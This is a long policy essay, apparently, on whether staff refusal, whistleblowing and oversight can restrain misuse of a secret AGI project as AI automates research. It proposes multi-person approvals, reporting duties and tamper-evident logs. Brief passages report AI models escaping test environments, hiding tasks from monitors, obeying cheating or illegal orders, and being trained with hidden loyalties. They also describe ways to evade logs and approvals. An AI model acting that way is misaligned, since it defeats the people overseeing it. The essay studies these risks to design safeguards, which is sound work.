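Leo Szilard, another physicist in Chicago, and 69 colleagues petitioned President Harry Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan knew the terms of surrender and had refused them. They sent the petition through official channels, where it moved slowly. It reached Stimson's office on 1 August, five days before the bombing of Hiroshima, and there is no sign that Truman ever saw it. The physicist Edward Teller later recalled that Robert Oppenheimer had talked him out of circulating an earlier version at Los Alamos. The army kept the petition secret for years after the war.

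The petition is dated 17 July, the day after the first successful test. By then the signatories had little work left to withhold, and they did not threaten to stop. A strike by the seventy scientists a year earlier might have delayed the bomb, but they had far less reason to strike while they thought Germany might be building one too.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, quit the atomic bomb project at Los Alamos. He had come with the British team because he feared a German bomb, and by his own account he decided to leave in late 1944, when he learned that Germany had given up its attempt. Security officers accused him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union. They could not support the accusation, but he agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, so they had no chance to decide whether they shared his view. The project continued without him. He later campaigned against nuclear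 weapons and shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

The scientists had more influence after the war, when they could speak in public and Congress had to decide who would run atomic energy. Many of them lobbied against an army-backed bill that would have given officers a large role. The bill failed, and the civilian alternative became law in 1946.

### An AI researcher's resignation

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic is the best recent test of what publicity can do. On 8 September 2026, Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, announced on X that he was resigning because both companies were "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight (Associated Press, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026). Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. One of them, Evan Hubinger, who leads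 the company's alignment science, added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan (Stanciuc, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, 2026).

Coxon relied on ordinary free speech rather than a whistleblower law, because he was criticising a private company, was giving up his job and did not need to disclose secrets to make his point. Hubinger took a different risk by agreeing with him while still employed.

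By 10 September, Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar and Republican senators Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating an AI safety bill, which they hoped to introduce within a week or so. Unnamed people familiar with the talks told Semafor that the resignation was a large part of the motive, according to LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

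The resignation was probably not the only cause. OpenAI and Anthropic had both announced that summer that their models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems. OpenAI was also urging Congress to pass a safety law. Coxon's posts may have turned existing worries into a negotiation, but the resignation probably did not start the debate.

By 9 September, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, had raised concerns about the bill, and senators disagreed about how far it should go (Gold, 2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*). By the end of the month the talks had stalled. Cruz said that the committee could take up a bill only after the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

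According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), there were three serious proposals by early December, and all would let the government block dangerous models. The strongest, a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Only that draft had sponsors from both parties, and none of the three had become law. Three months is a short time for Congress, so Coxon's resignation may still prove to have mattered.

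An engineer on a secret state project could not easily do what Coxon did, because people who have had access to highly classified information usually have to submit what they write about their work for government review before they publish it. She could announce that she had resigned over safety, but readers would have to trust her about the rest, whereas Coxon could at least point to incidents that the companies had already admitted.

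### Why some efforts succeeded

The cases are too few and too different to separate one cause from another, but comparing them rules out some simple explanations.

| Case | Legal basis | How leaders responded | Outside body |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korean officers | A defence if the order was unlawful | Repeated the orders; dismissed Hong | Parliament ended martial law within hours |
| Ukraine complaint | Statutory route to Congress | Withheld the complaint; fired the inspector general | House of Representatives impeached; Senate acquitted |
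| Complaint about Gabbard | Statutory route to Congress | Gave no instructions for over eight months | Committee leaders backed Gabbard |
| Dismissed inspectors general | Right to notice and reasons | Replaced them | Court found a violation but did not reinstate them |
| Chicago scientists | None | Considered the report; delayed the petition | None during the war |
| Coxon | No special protection used | No known reprisal | Senators negotiated; no law by early December |

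A legal right was not enough in any of these cases. The employee who complained about Gabbard had an explicit right to contact Congress but could not use it safely for months. The inspectors general had a right to notice and won their argument in court, but were not reinstated. The South Korean officers resisted most successfully, although they had only a legal defence they might later have to prove.

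The law still gave other people ways to act. Atkinson could tell a committee in 2019 that an urgent complaint existed because a statute defined such complaints and set a deadline for sending them. The committee could then demand a particular document instead of responding to a rumour. South Korea's constitution let legislators pass a vote that the president had to obey. Without that power, the legislators who filled the chamber could only have protested.

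In these cases, people's positions mattered more than their numbers. Seventy scientists signed a petition that had no effect, while one colonel with authority over Seoul's airspace delayed a helicopter force by asking a question. Numbers may matter more when people act together, but none of these cases includes a mass refusal by technical staff. The South Korean officers also didn't need to agree on a plan, since each only had to be slow at a point where the operation depended on him.

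Publicity helped when someone could act on it. Press coverage in September 2019 made it harder for the White House to keep withholding the complaint from the House of Representatives, which already wanted it. Coxon reached a far larger audience than most whistleblowers, but senators still had to agree on a bill. The complaint about Gabbard also drew heavy coverage, but the coverage did not get Congress the underlying report.

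An outside body willing to act made the most visible difference. Legislatures acted partly for political reasons, since opposition parties controlled the South Korean Assembly and the American House. But 18 members of Yoon's own party joined the vote to end martial law, so party loyalty does not always decide how legislators vote. Courts were more independent than legislatures but slower, and in both South Korea and the inspectors general's case they confirmed what the law was only after the event.

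All of this evidence comes from cases that became known. A director might drop an improper order because an engineer asks for it in writing, and she may never mention it. Or he might quietly take her off the project without the matter becoming public. Neither case would be counted as a success or failure of the protections, so outsiders cannot tell which kind is more common.

Secrecy also distorts the record, so known cases may make staff look more effective than they would be in a secret AGI project. An operation carried out on live television leaves hundreds of witnesses, while one inside a classified computer system may leave only a few log entries, controlled by the people responsible. Inspectors general can fill in part of the record by publishing how many complaints they receive and reject, but their counts omit employees who decided that complaining was not worth the risk.

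## What is left of the check once AI systems do most of the work?

Automation weakens all three parts of the check. If engineers refuse a task, the director can give it to an AI system. Fewer people see anything they could report, and a director who needs only a handful of staff can choose them for loyalty. AI research had not reached that point by late 2026, because the AI systems doing much of the work still needed people to direct them and often to step in when they failed. But using a finished model takes far less labour than building the next one, so a director could misuse AI without much help from staff long before AI could run the whole project.

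### How much of the research AI did in late 2026

By mid-August 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks) were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every workday put in by OpenAI's researchers, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Before June, the agents had worked fewer hours than the researchers. The company had also reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028.

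Hours of agent time overstate how complete the automation was. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Agents did very little high-level planning, and people still chose the research priorities and decided whether to scale up, pause or release a model. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November agents could complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (running finished models).

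Anthropic's figures are similar. Anthropic says its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). In the second quarter of 2026, its staff added eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, calculates that if the new code was as good as the old, coding agents alone had more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher could get done. Some of his colleagues disagree.

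METR also spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic from the inside. It estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the speed-up to AI, as Lorica (2026) summarises in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The speed-up estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the tests. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold for automated research.

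Outsiders would struggle to estimate how much a state project still depended on its staff. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. A secret project would have stronger reasons to hide how few people it still needed.

A government that started a project with late-2026 technology would need a large research staff to stay at the frontier. It would need far fewer people to search opposition candidates' messages with a model it already had. The search would mostly involve connecting a database, writing queries and sorting the results, which is the kind of well-defined work that AI agents do best.

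### Giving refused work to a machine

When an engineer refuses an order today, the director has to persuade her, wait, or explain the order to somebody else, who may also refuse. Once an AI agent can do the task, the director can instruct it directly, so the engineer may never receive the order she still has a legal right to refuse.

In *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, the legal scholars O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) argue that a president's human subordinates have reasons to resist an unlawful order. The law protects many of them if they refuse, a later administration might prosecute them if they obey, and they have moral and political commitments of their own. By default, AI systems in government would have none of these reasons. O'Keefe and his co-authors expect the government to optimise its systems for obedience unless the law requires something else, and they expect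 officials to respond by giving their most controversial tasks to AI.

Their article sets out a research agenda and does not test these predictions. Nils Köbis and colleagues published some evidence in *Nature* in 2025, from experiments with more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, participants saw the results of die rolls and earned more for reporting higher numbers. Some wrote instructions for another person or a language model, such as GPT-4, to report for them. When the instructions called for complete cheating, human agents carried them out in roughly 25 to 40% of cases and the models in roughly 60 to 95%. The researchers found the same pattern when the task was to declare income for tax.

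Delegating to a machine also made people more willing to cheat. About 95% of participants were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. Among those who could only set a machine's general goal, on a scale from accuracy to profit, 12 to 16% were honest. They could profit without telling the machine to lie. A director might likewise feel more comfortable asking an agent to "find anything useful about these candidates" than telling an engineer exactly which law to break.

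These experiments involved small sums, and the models were well out of date by late 2026. Newer models may refuse more often. But the participants had to use the models as they were, whereas the director of an AGI project could order a version trained not to refuse. Explicit prohibitions reduced the cheating but usually didn't eliminate it, and the most effective ones were in the user's own instructions, which in an AGI project the director would write.

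Forethought's coup paper is less pessimistic than O'Keefe and his co-authors about what happens by default. It expects pressure on governments to make their AI follow the law and ethical norms, particularly in the armed forces, where scrutiny is greatest. But it warns that leaders who push hard for AI that obeys them personally may get it. In one of its scenarios, a country in a tense rivalry buys robot soldiers in a hurry and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. In some situations the robots obey illegal orders. A secret AGI project would get much less of the outside scrutiny Forethought relies on, so O'Keefe and his co-authors' prediction seems more likely to hold there.

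The director may also be able to bypass staff who control one model by using another. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the computing power assigned to models of that class fell by 59% in a week. Researchers moved other work onto the idle machines, which offset about 85% of the decline. They were following the rules, and OpenAI presents the episode as a lesson about pacing AI development. But if a team refused to let the director use the newest model, he could similarly turn to last year's, which might search messages just as well.

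### Fewer people who could report

People in a large organisation learn what their colleagues are doing partly by helping them. An engineer who could not connect a model to a new database used to ask another team for help, and someone there might wonder why she wanted to connect them. At OpenAI, agents now answer many of these questions. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with faulty experiments have seen attendance fall, and one has stopped holding them. This is good for productivity, but it means that fewer people see what their colleagues are working on.

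Security rules can hide how few people still have access to the most powerful AI systems. Fisher (2025) notes in *Liberty by Design* that some laboratories already limit which technical staff may use their newest systems. An employee who lost access would not find this alarming, and might not know who still had it. Eventually one person could be the only user of an extremely powerful system without anybody else knowing.

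Harris and Harris share this worry. They quote a researcher who said that the inner circle at OpenAI might at some point consist only of its president, Greg Brockman. In a state project, the equivalent might be a political appointee on a four-year term. Harris and Harris expect AI to let someone like that launch a crippling cyberattack from a single console, without anyone else approving or knowing about it.

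O'Keefe and his co-authors point out that the public learned from government insiders about the My Lai massacre, the secret history of the Vietnam War known as the Pentagon Papers, the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib, and the surveillance programmes that Edward Snowden revealed. They argue that government AI will not expose such things by default, because its developers will have to design it to keep secrets. They add that it may be hard to prove afterwards that a government system carried out an online attack, such as hacking a politician.

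#### The arithmetic of reporting

In the simplest model of reporting, each of the *n* people who know about a misuse has the same chance *p* of reporting it, whatever the others do. The chance that at least one of them reports it is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

The second column of the table sets *p* at 1%. The third is for a project whose director has screened the staff for loyalty, which halves each person's chance of reporting. The last column drops the assumption that people decide independently. Here, half of all projects are assumed to have a culture in which everyone's chance is 2%, and in the other half nobody ever reports, so the average is still 1%.

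| People who know | 1% each | 0.5% each, after screening | 1% on average, but depending on the project's culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 99% | 92% | 50% |
| 50 | 39% | 22% | 32% |
| 5 | 5% | 2.5% | 5% |

The individual percentages are invented, but the pattern does not depend on their exact values. If almost every witness is timid or loyal, a director can still expect to be exposed when there are 500 of them, but can expect to get away with it when there are only five. For five people to be as strong a check as 500, each would need about a 63% chance of reporting, and few organisations can count on their staff to be that brave.

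The last column suggests that the simple model overstates how much automation lowers the chance of a report. If everyone at a project shares the same fear, hundreds of extra witnesses add very little to that chance. Cutting staff from 500 people to five then lowers it from 50% to 5%, which is still a large drop but smaller than the simple model's drop from 99%.

Group size may also change how each person behaves. People in a crowd of witnesses often assume that somebody else will act, so each person on a staff of five might feel more responsible than each person on a staff of 500. But the five would also know that if one of them reported something, the director would have only five suspects, which could discourage them from reporting. The second effect is probably stronger in a secret project, where a person who reports could lose their career and security clearance.

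The model also treats the misuse as a single event. If the director did something improper twenty times, and each of five people had an independent 1% chance of reporting it each time, the chance of at least one report would be 63%. In practice the chances would not be independent, because a person who kept quiet about the first search has become partly responsible for it, which makes the second harder to report.

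Finally, the model gives every report equal weight, but one defector from a small group could do more damage than several from a large one. Someone in a group of five probably knows the whole plan and can hand over the order, while most people in a group of 500 would have seen only a fragment, which an inspector general might dismiss as speculation.

#### What one refusal does to the next

In his obedience experiments at Yale in the early 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram measured how strongly people can influence one another. An experimenter told each participant to give a man electric shocks for wrong answers, rising in steps to 450 volts. The shocks were fake and the man was an actor. In the version Milgram used as a baseline, 26 of 40 participants continued to 450 volts.

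In another version, the participant worked beside two other people, who were also actors. One refused to continue after 150 volts, and the second stopped at 210. This time 90% of the 40 participants defied the experimenter and stopped before the end, up from 35%, even though the order, the experimenter and the victim's protests were much the same.

When the two actors obeyed, 29 of 40 participants gave the full series of shocks, only slightly more than when participants were alone. An engineer who works with agents that carry out every instruction is in a similar position. The agents' obedience may not make her much more likely to comply, but she no longer has a colleague who might refuse first.

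In another version of Milgram's experiment, participants did a supporting task while another actor pressed the switch, and 37 of 40 stayed until the end. This is a warning about jobs in which people supervise AI agents. An engineer who would never search the candidates' messages herself might approve a list of forty completed tasks that includes the search.

Later researchers found in Milgram's records that many participants had doubted the shocks were real, which makes his exact percentages unreliable. The comparison between versions is more reliable, because participants in all of them had grounds for doubt. The experiments also lasted only about an hour, and participants lost nothing by walking out, so a colleague's example might have less influence on people who would lose their careers by following it.

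### Choosing the few who remain

A leader who wants personal loyalty usually has to accept less competent staff. Fisher writes that the most capable people often refuse to serve a would-be tyrant, who has to recruit weaker ones and ends up with an ineffective inner circle. AI could remove that disadvantage, because a loyal but mediocre official with a very capable model may do the job as well as the expert who refused it.

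Needing fewer staff also helps the director. Suppose the country has 1,000 people who can do frontier AI research, and 100 of them are personally devoted to the president. The director could fill 50 posts with devotees, but if he had 500 posts, he would have to fill most of them with people whose first loyalty was to the constitution, to science or to their own careers. If AI did the technical work, he could also choose people he trusted from outside the 1,000.

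In the table, the two effects together cut the chance of a report from 99% to 2.5% when five loyal employees replace 500 ordinary ones.

An oath to the constitution would also do less in a group like this. An appeal to the oath is unlikely to sway five people who owe their jobs to the director, and it would have no effect on the AI agents.

Staff outside the inner circle would also matter less. A president has always depended on layers of managers to turn his wishes into instructions, and some of those wishes get lost or weakened on the way. O'Keefe and his co-authors describe AI as a possible "cognitive proxy" that could apply the president's preferences to decisions at every level of the executive branch. If this worked, he could get much of what he wanted from officials who had no particular loyalty to him.

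The director may not be able to rely even on a loyal inner circle. Forethought points out that the leader of a successful coup could replace his closest allies with AI too. An accomplice who understood this would have a selfish reason to report the plan while somebody could still stop it. Many loyalists in the past have changed sides when they thought their leader would lose or turn on them. Self-interest may be a better protection than conscience, but it works only if the accomplice thinks that far ahead and trusts whoever receives the report.

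### Jobs that still need people

People in several other jobs would be able to obstruct the director for longer than researchers would. They can log in to restricted systems, approve spending, keep the buildings running or command armed forces. O'Keefe and his co-authors note that governments adopt software slowly and clumsily, so people could keep many of these jobs for years after AI could do them.

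An administrator who holds the only login for a database can block a search by an AI agent, however capable the agent is. But an agent usually works with the permissions of the person who started it, so if a director can open the database, his agent can too. A president could order an agency to give the director that access, and the official who granted it might think it was for routine maintenance.

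Budget officers are a good check on large training runs because the runs cost so much, but they are unlikely to notice the misuse of a finished model. In mid-August 2026, a tenth of the people in OpenAI's research organisation were each using more than $7,000 worth of agent time a day, at the prices the company charges customers. By November, the figure for top researchers had reached $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen. If the search of candidates' messages cost $7,000, it would look like a normal day's use by one of these researchers.

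Technicians, electricians and guards could shut down a data centre, and machines will not replace them soon. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, which could fall below $1 with mass production, but robots still need a lot of technical progress before they can match people at every physical task. But these workers see almost nothing of what the computers are doing. A technician who replaces a failed chip cannot tell whether it was modelling proteins or reading a senator's messages. Turning off the power would also stop all the lawful work, so she would need to be very sure that the computers were being misused.

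Commanders are in a stronger position, because they usually know what they have been told to do. The officers who stalled in South Korea in 2024 mattered because the president had no other way to get people into the parliament building. A leader who wants to arrest opponents or close a legislature will need soldiers or police until robots can do their work, though he may not need to automate the whole army. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the forces could not intervene. A leader who only wanted to win an election by spying on his rivals would not need soldiers.

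So the people who could still stop a scheme often don't know about it. The engineer who reads the agents' logs may have evidence but no way to stop the agents, and the technician who can cut the power has no evidence. Under partial automation these people can still talk to each other, if secrecy rules let them.

### Partial and near-complete automation

Partial automation can make some employees more powerful. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks. Suppose a plan to train a hidden loyalty into a model has ten steps, and AI agents can do nine of them. The person who does the tenth can still delay the whole plan, and she may be harder to replace than before because few people still have her skill.

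If AI agents do nine of the ten steps in a task, the employee who does the tenth can still block it by refusing, but that power is fragile. The director now has to win over or deceive one person instead of ten, and the next generation of agents may take over the tenth step. The employee is also less likely to know what her step is for.

| | Partial automation | Near-complete automation |
|---|---|---|
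| Refusal | Staff at the remaining human steps can delay or stop a scheme | Mostly limited to physical work and command of forces |
| Disclosure | Dozens or hundreds of people see parts of the work | A few people, or one, see any of it |
| Allegiance | The director must hire many people for their skill | The director can hire a few people for loyalty alone |

AI development in late 2026 was in the first column, which gives staff leverage they may not have for long. Fisher tells researchers and government employees that their voices matter today and will stop mattering once AI has replaced them. He probably overstates how sudden the change will be. Forethought does not expect full automation to happen overnight, and even OpenAI's automated researcher is supposed to work under human supervision, though a dozen supervisors would fit that description as well as a thousand.

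While people still do part of the training, a plan to give a model a hidden loyalty would require several of them to take part or overlook it. Once AI agents do nearly all of the training, Forethought warns, a laboratory's chief executive could tell them to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him, without any other human knowing. Those models would then build the generation after that. If a government hired more staff only then, it might be too late, because the new staff could be checking the work of systems already loyal to someone else.

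An observer could not tell from the size of the payroll when a project had moved from one column to the other. A project could have 500 researchers working on medicine and materials science while five people ran the most capable model, and only those five would count as potential whistleblowers.

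## Can the protections be redesigned for a project run mostly by AI?

The protections can be partly redesigned. Congress could require the project's computers to get approval from several people before taking certain steps, and to send a copy of the records to someone the director cannot dismiss. These rules would restore some of the witnesses that automation removes. They would cost little money but would slow the project down and expose its secrets to more people. A president could still defeat most of the rules by replacing the people involved, if Congress let him, but misusing the AI secretly would be much harder.

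### Decisions that need several people

Congress could give staff back the chance to refuse by requiring human approval for a few steps that are rare and hard to undo. The obvious candidates are starting a large training run, changing the rules a model follows, giving a new person access to the strongest model, and switching off that model's logs.

The law might require three named people to approve each of these steps. One could work for the project's head of security, one for the department's chief lawyer, and one for an independent board like the one Hastings-Woodhouse proposes. All three would swear the constitutional oath. Because they would have different bosses, the director could not threaten all their careers at once. The inspector general should stay out of these approvals, since that office may later have to investigate them.

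Software has to enforce the rule, or the director can tell an agent to ignore it. Each approver could hold a separate digital key, and the system that opens accounts would do nothing until all three had signed the same request. Harris and Harris look to nuclear weapons for ideas about codes and keys, but they note that a nuclear operator chooses little more than where to aim and whether to launch, while someone using an AI model can type anything. People who approve an account are therefore approving thousands of later requests that they haven't seen. They should at least approve it only for a stated purpose and a limited time. Harris and Harris would also stop anyone from using a highly persuasive model alone.

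All this takes time, which a project may not have during a cyberattack. Harris and Harris suggest letting a small group make some urgent decisions, within narrow limits.

Routine research is harder to accommodate. Technical staff often fine-tune models (train them a little further), and any fine-tuning could remove a model's restrictions. Requiring three signatures for every experiment would nearly halt research. Forethought suggests requiring more signatures for work that uses more computing power, and logging the rest for later review. That is reasonable, but a director could split a large job into small ones, or find that a small job was enough to remove the restrictions.

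A waiting period before new approvers could sign would at least stop a leader from dismissing an approver who refused and getting a replacement's signature the same day. Changes to the software that checks the keys would also have to require three signatures.

### Approval by habit

Requiring a person's approval provides no check if that person signs everything. In a largely automated project, an AI system would probably prepare each request, summarise it and recommend a decision. People tend to rely too much on such recommendations, which researchers call automation bias.

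*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 people of similar age and education in nine countries. Participants judged from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile, then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. In rounds where they could check the answer against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%, including trials in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the researchers estimate that 8.3% of cadets and 18.2% of the public followed it.

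Experts also sometimes follow wrong AI advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts made 560 estimates, with AI advice, of the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample. Wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement 38 times, or in about 7% of the estimates. Good advice led them to correct a wrong judgement only 29 times. The experts did not give in to wrong advice more often under time pressure, but their errors were larger.

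If each of three approvers independently had an 18.2% chance of accepting a bad recommendation, all three would accept it only 0.6% of the time. But if they all read the same misleading summary, they may well make the same mistake, and the figure could be much closer to 18%.

Real approvers might also do worse than the people in these studies. Participants in the aircraft experiment gave their own answer before they saw any advice, which reduces over-reliance, according to *Trusting the Tool* (2026). They also saw wrong advice often, whereas nearly all the requests in a real project would be proper. Kahn and her co-authors cite a review which found that people made significantly more of these errors when the automation was consistently very accurate. A better AI system could therefore make its human approvers less likely to catch a rare improper request.

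Training may help, but probably not enough. The cadets knew more about AI than the public did, but the study can't show that this is why they did better. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) cites a review that found automation bias in both experts and novices and concluded that training alone does not prevent it. People's behaviour also changes over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes judges in Kentucky who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then gradually returned to their earlier habits. Testing approvers in their first month would therefore reveal little about how they will behave in their third year.

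The project could give approvers only a few requests a week, and have them write down a decision based on the original request before seeing the AI's summary. Forethought wants a team of testers to try to get unauthorised access to models, and the same team could send approvers fake improper requests. If an approver accepted 12 of 40 fakes in a year, the board would know that she was missing 30% of them. The fakes would also make refusal easier, because an approver who turned down a real request from the director could say she had taken it for a test.

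Without such tests, the signatures might even help the director. He could point to three approvals as evidence that an improper request was lawful.

### A duty to report

Federal ethics rules already tell civil servants to disclose waste, fraud, abuse and corruption to "appropriate authorities". Like the duty that Harris and Harris propose, these rules set no deadline and name no particular office. A workable version of the duty could require each approver to send the inspector general and a congressional committee a signed statement every two weeks. The statement would list the decisions she had approved or refused and any attempt to get around the rules, or say that there was nothing to report.

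A routine statement has two advantages over a hotline. Everybody files on the same day, so filing does not mark anyone as a complainant. An approver who wants to hide something also has to commit a crime, by lying in writing to an inspector general, instead of just keeping quiet. In the simple model of reporting, raising each of five people's chance of reporting from 1% to 20% would raise the chance of at least one report from 5% to 67%, though nobody knows whether a duty to file would have that large an effect.

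Fear keeps some people quiet, but many employees don't report wrongdoing because they believe their organisation can't or won't do anything about it, according to research cited in *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023). A duty to report makes silence riskier without making reports more useful, so the law should also require the recipient to answer within, say, ten days and explain what it has done. Even then, reporting a superior would remain risky. Boise State University's *The Whistleblowing Paradox* (2026) describes the record of reporting systems as "decidedly mixed".

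A broad duty to report would also lead staff to file a lot of useless reports to protect themselves. Congress could limit the duty to a few events that are easy to recognise, such as a missing log, an account with no named user or an attempt to bypass an approver. Staff would keep the right to report anything else. Only an outside body, not the director, should be able to punish staff who fail to report.

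The penalty could also discourage reporting, because an approver who had kept quiet about one improper account would be confessing to an offence if she reported the next. A promise of leniency for late reports would make it safer for her to come forward, and would give the director's accomplices a reason to desert him. But the duty would do little to stop committed loyalists, who would sign a false statement.

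### A minimum number of people who know

Kahn and her co-authors report that a US Army corps using an AI targeting system called Maven, with only twenty people, performed about as well as a targeting unit in the Iraq war that had needed more than two thousand support staff. An AGI project's staff could shrink in the same way, leaving fewer potential witnesses even if nobody intended that.

Congress could require that some minimum number of people, say fifty, be able to see at any time who is using the strongest models, how much computing power each person is using and for what stated purpose. Forethought advises keeping many employees informed but doesn't give a number. The law would have to count only people with this access. Otherwise, the director could meet the requirement with fifty researchers who work on new medicines and know nothing about the strongest models.

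At the median pay that Anthropic's engineers report, fifty people would cost about $28 million a year, very little for a project of this size. Security is a bigger problem than money, because each of them would be a target for foreign spies. But the fifty would not need copies of the models, and a list of users is much less useful to a spy than a model. They would also need real work, because people who only watch a screen soon stop paying attention and lose the skills to understand what they see.

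Some of the fifty staff should work for someone the president can't dismiss. Fifteen could work for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. They could watch the project and report on it, but they probably could not serve as approvers with the power to block a decision. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that Congress may not give executive power to an official it can remove, in that case the head of the GAO.

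The approvers would have the opposite weakness, because they could block a decision but the president might be able to fire them. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether oversight bodies such as inspectors general can stay independent of the president as the Supreme Court moves towards giving him full control of the executive branch.

A president could also leave the posts empty. Vacancies at the Merit Systems Protection Board hurt employees waiting for rulings, but an AGI law could make vacancies stall the project instead. If fewer than fifty informed staff remained, the software would block new accounts and large training runs. A president who dismissed these staff would then delay his own project, though he might claim emergency powers and order engineers to remove the block.

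Even an independent body might not use its powers. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request an outside review of its risk reports. It had not requested one for the August 2026 report, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*. A law could make such reviews automatic, so that they don't depend on the overseers' initiative.

### Records that inspectors can search

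Automation does help investigators in one way, because an AI agent produces text at nearly every step, while five officials planning something in a room may leave no record. Forethought argues that AI systems are "in principle much more auditable than humans" because they write out their reasoning and leave records that other AI systems can check. It wants the government to log all its use of AI and treat the logs as federal records, which officials may not destroy at will. Software would flag suspicious use to a court or a congressional committee.

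People could not read all these logs unaided. The Next Web reports that contractors who tested Anthropic's models produced around 133 million exchanges in about a year. One person working full time would need more than a thousand years to read them at one minute each. An inspector's AI tool could find every session that mentioned an opposition candidate and compare each one with the user's official duties, as Forethought recommends. The tool could also help detect misuse that becomes clear only across many sessions.

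In the same episode, a setting meant only for internal use switched off both the filters that block dangerous requests and the logging of suspicious exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. As a result, none of those exchanges reached a reviewer, and investigators could find them only by going back to the raw transcripts. A director who controlled such a setting could hide his own use of a model, and if he also controlled the transcripts, he could delete them.

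The company that supplies the model may not be able to provide the logs. Forethought notes that government contracts often require companies to keep no data, which leaves the agency with the only copy. If a committee had to ask for the logs, the director would also have time to alter them. It would be better to send each entry, as the system creates it, to storage controlled by the inspector general, with a second copy held for Congress.

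A technique that Forethought recommends for protecting models could also protect these records. Software can calculate a digital fingerprint of a file, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character. If each log entry contains the fingerprint of the entry before it, an altered entry will no longer match the fingerprint stored in the next one. The director could still recalculate all the later fingerprints, so somebody outside the project has to hold a recent one for comparison.

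That exposes changes to the records, but it doesn't reveal unrecorded use of the model. If the director copied the model to a separate set of machines, the official log would be accurate but incomplete. Inspectors could compare the computing recorded in the logs with the amount the chips had done. This should reveal a secret training run, which needs enormous computing power, but a search of a few candidates' messages might use too little to notice.

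Even a complete log can't reveal everything. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1, a model from September 2026, was among the most capable it had tested at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning and at completing hidden tasks undetected. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Inspectors should therefore rely more on the instructions people gave and the files the agents opened than on the agents' stated reasons.

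If the project supplied the inspectors' AI tools, a director who had built a hidden loyalty into its models might have built it into those tools as well. Tools from another developer would be safer but possibly much weaker, especially if the government had merged all the leading laboratories into one project.

Finally, a searchable archive is dangerous if misused. A foreign spy could learn from it what the government was working on, and the director could search it for employees who had asked a model about whistleblower law. The system should log every search and show that log to the inspector general and Congress.

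### AI systems that report misuse

Forethought would also have AI systems alert independent people when somebody asks for help with a coup. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) sets out rules for such reports. A system would first tell an internal compliance office, and could go straight to an independent auditor or a regulator only in urgent cases. Somebody would screen each report before treating it as genuine. The paper cites earlier tests showing that models can send such reports without a user's instruction, but developers may not want them to. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) tells Claude to refuse to help with illegitimate seizures of power, even if Anthropic asks. If Claude finds apparent fraud during a task, however, it should generally raise concerns or decline to continue rather than act alone. Models also don't always resist misuse. In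 Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more likely than Claude Opus 5, another recent model, to go along with misuse and to accept claims of authorisation that it could not verify.

Anthropic has good reasons for caution. A model often sees only part of a situation, somebody may have planted false evidence to provoke it, and many copies can repeat the same mistake. If a project ran ten million sessions a month and its models wrongly reported one in 10,000, an inspector general would receive a thousand false reports a month. The intelligence community's inspector general has recently received about one urgent concern complaint a month. Reports from AI systems would be more useful for choosing which logs to read first. A director could also easily stop them, because whoever trains a model can train it not to report.

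### One official and the strongest model

A senior official asks the director for private use of the project's strongest model. He says he needs it for sensitive national security work, but he wants it to plan his party's election campaign.

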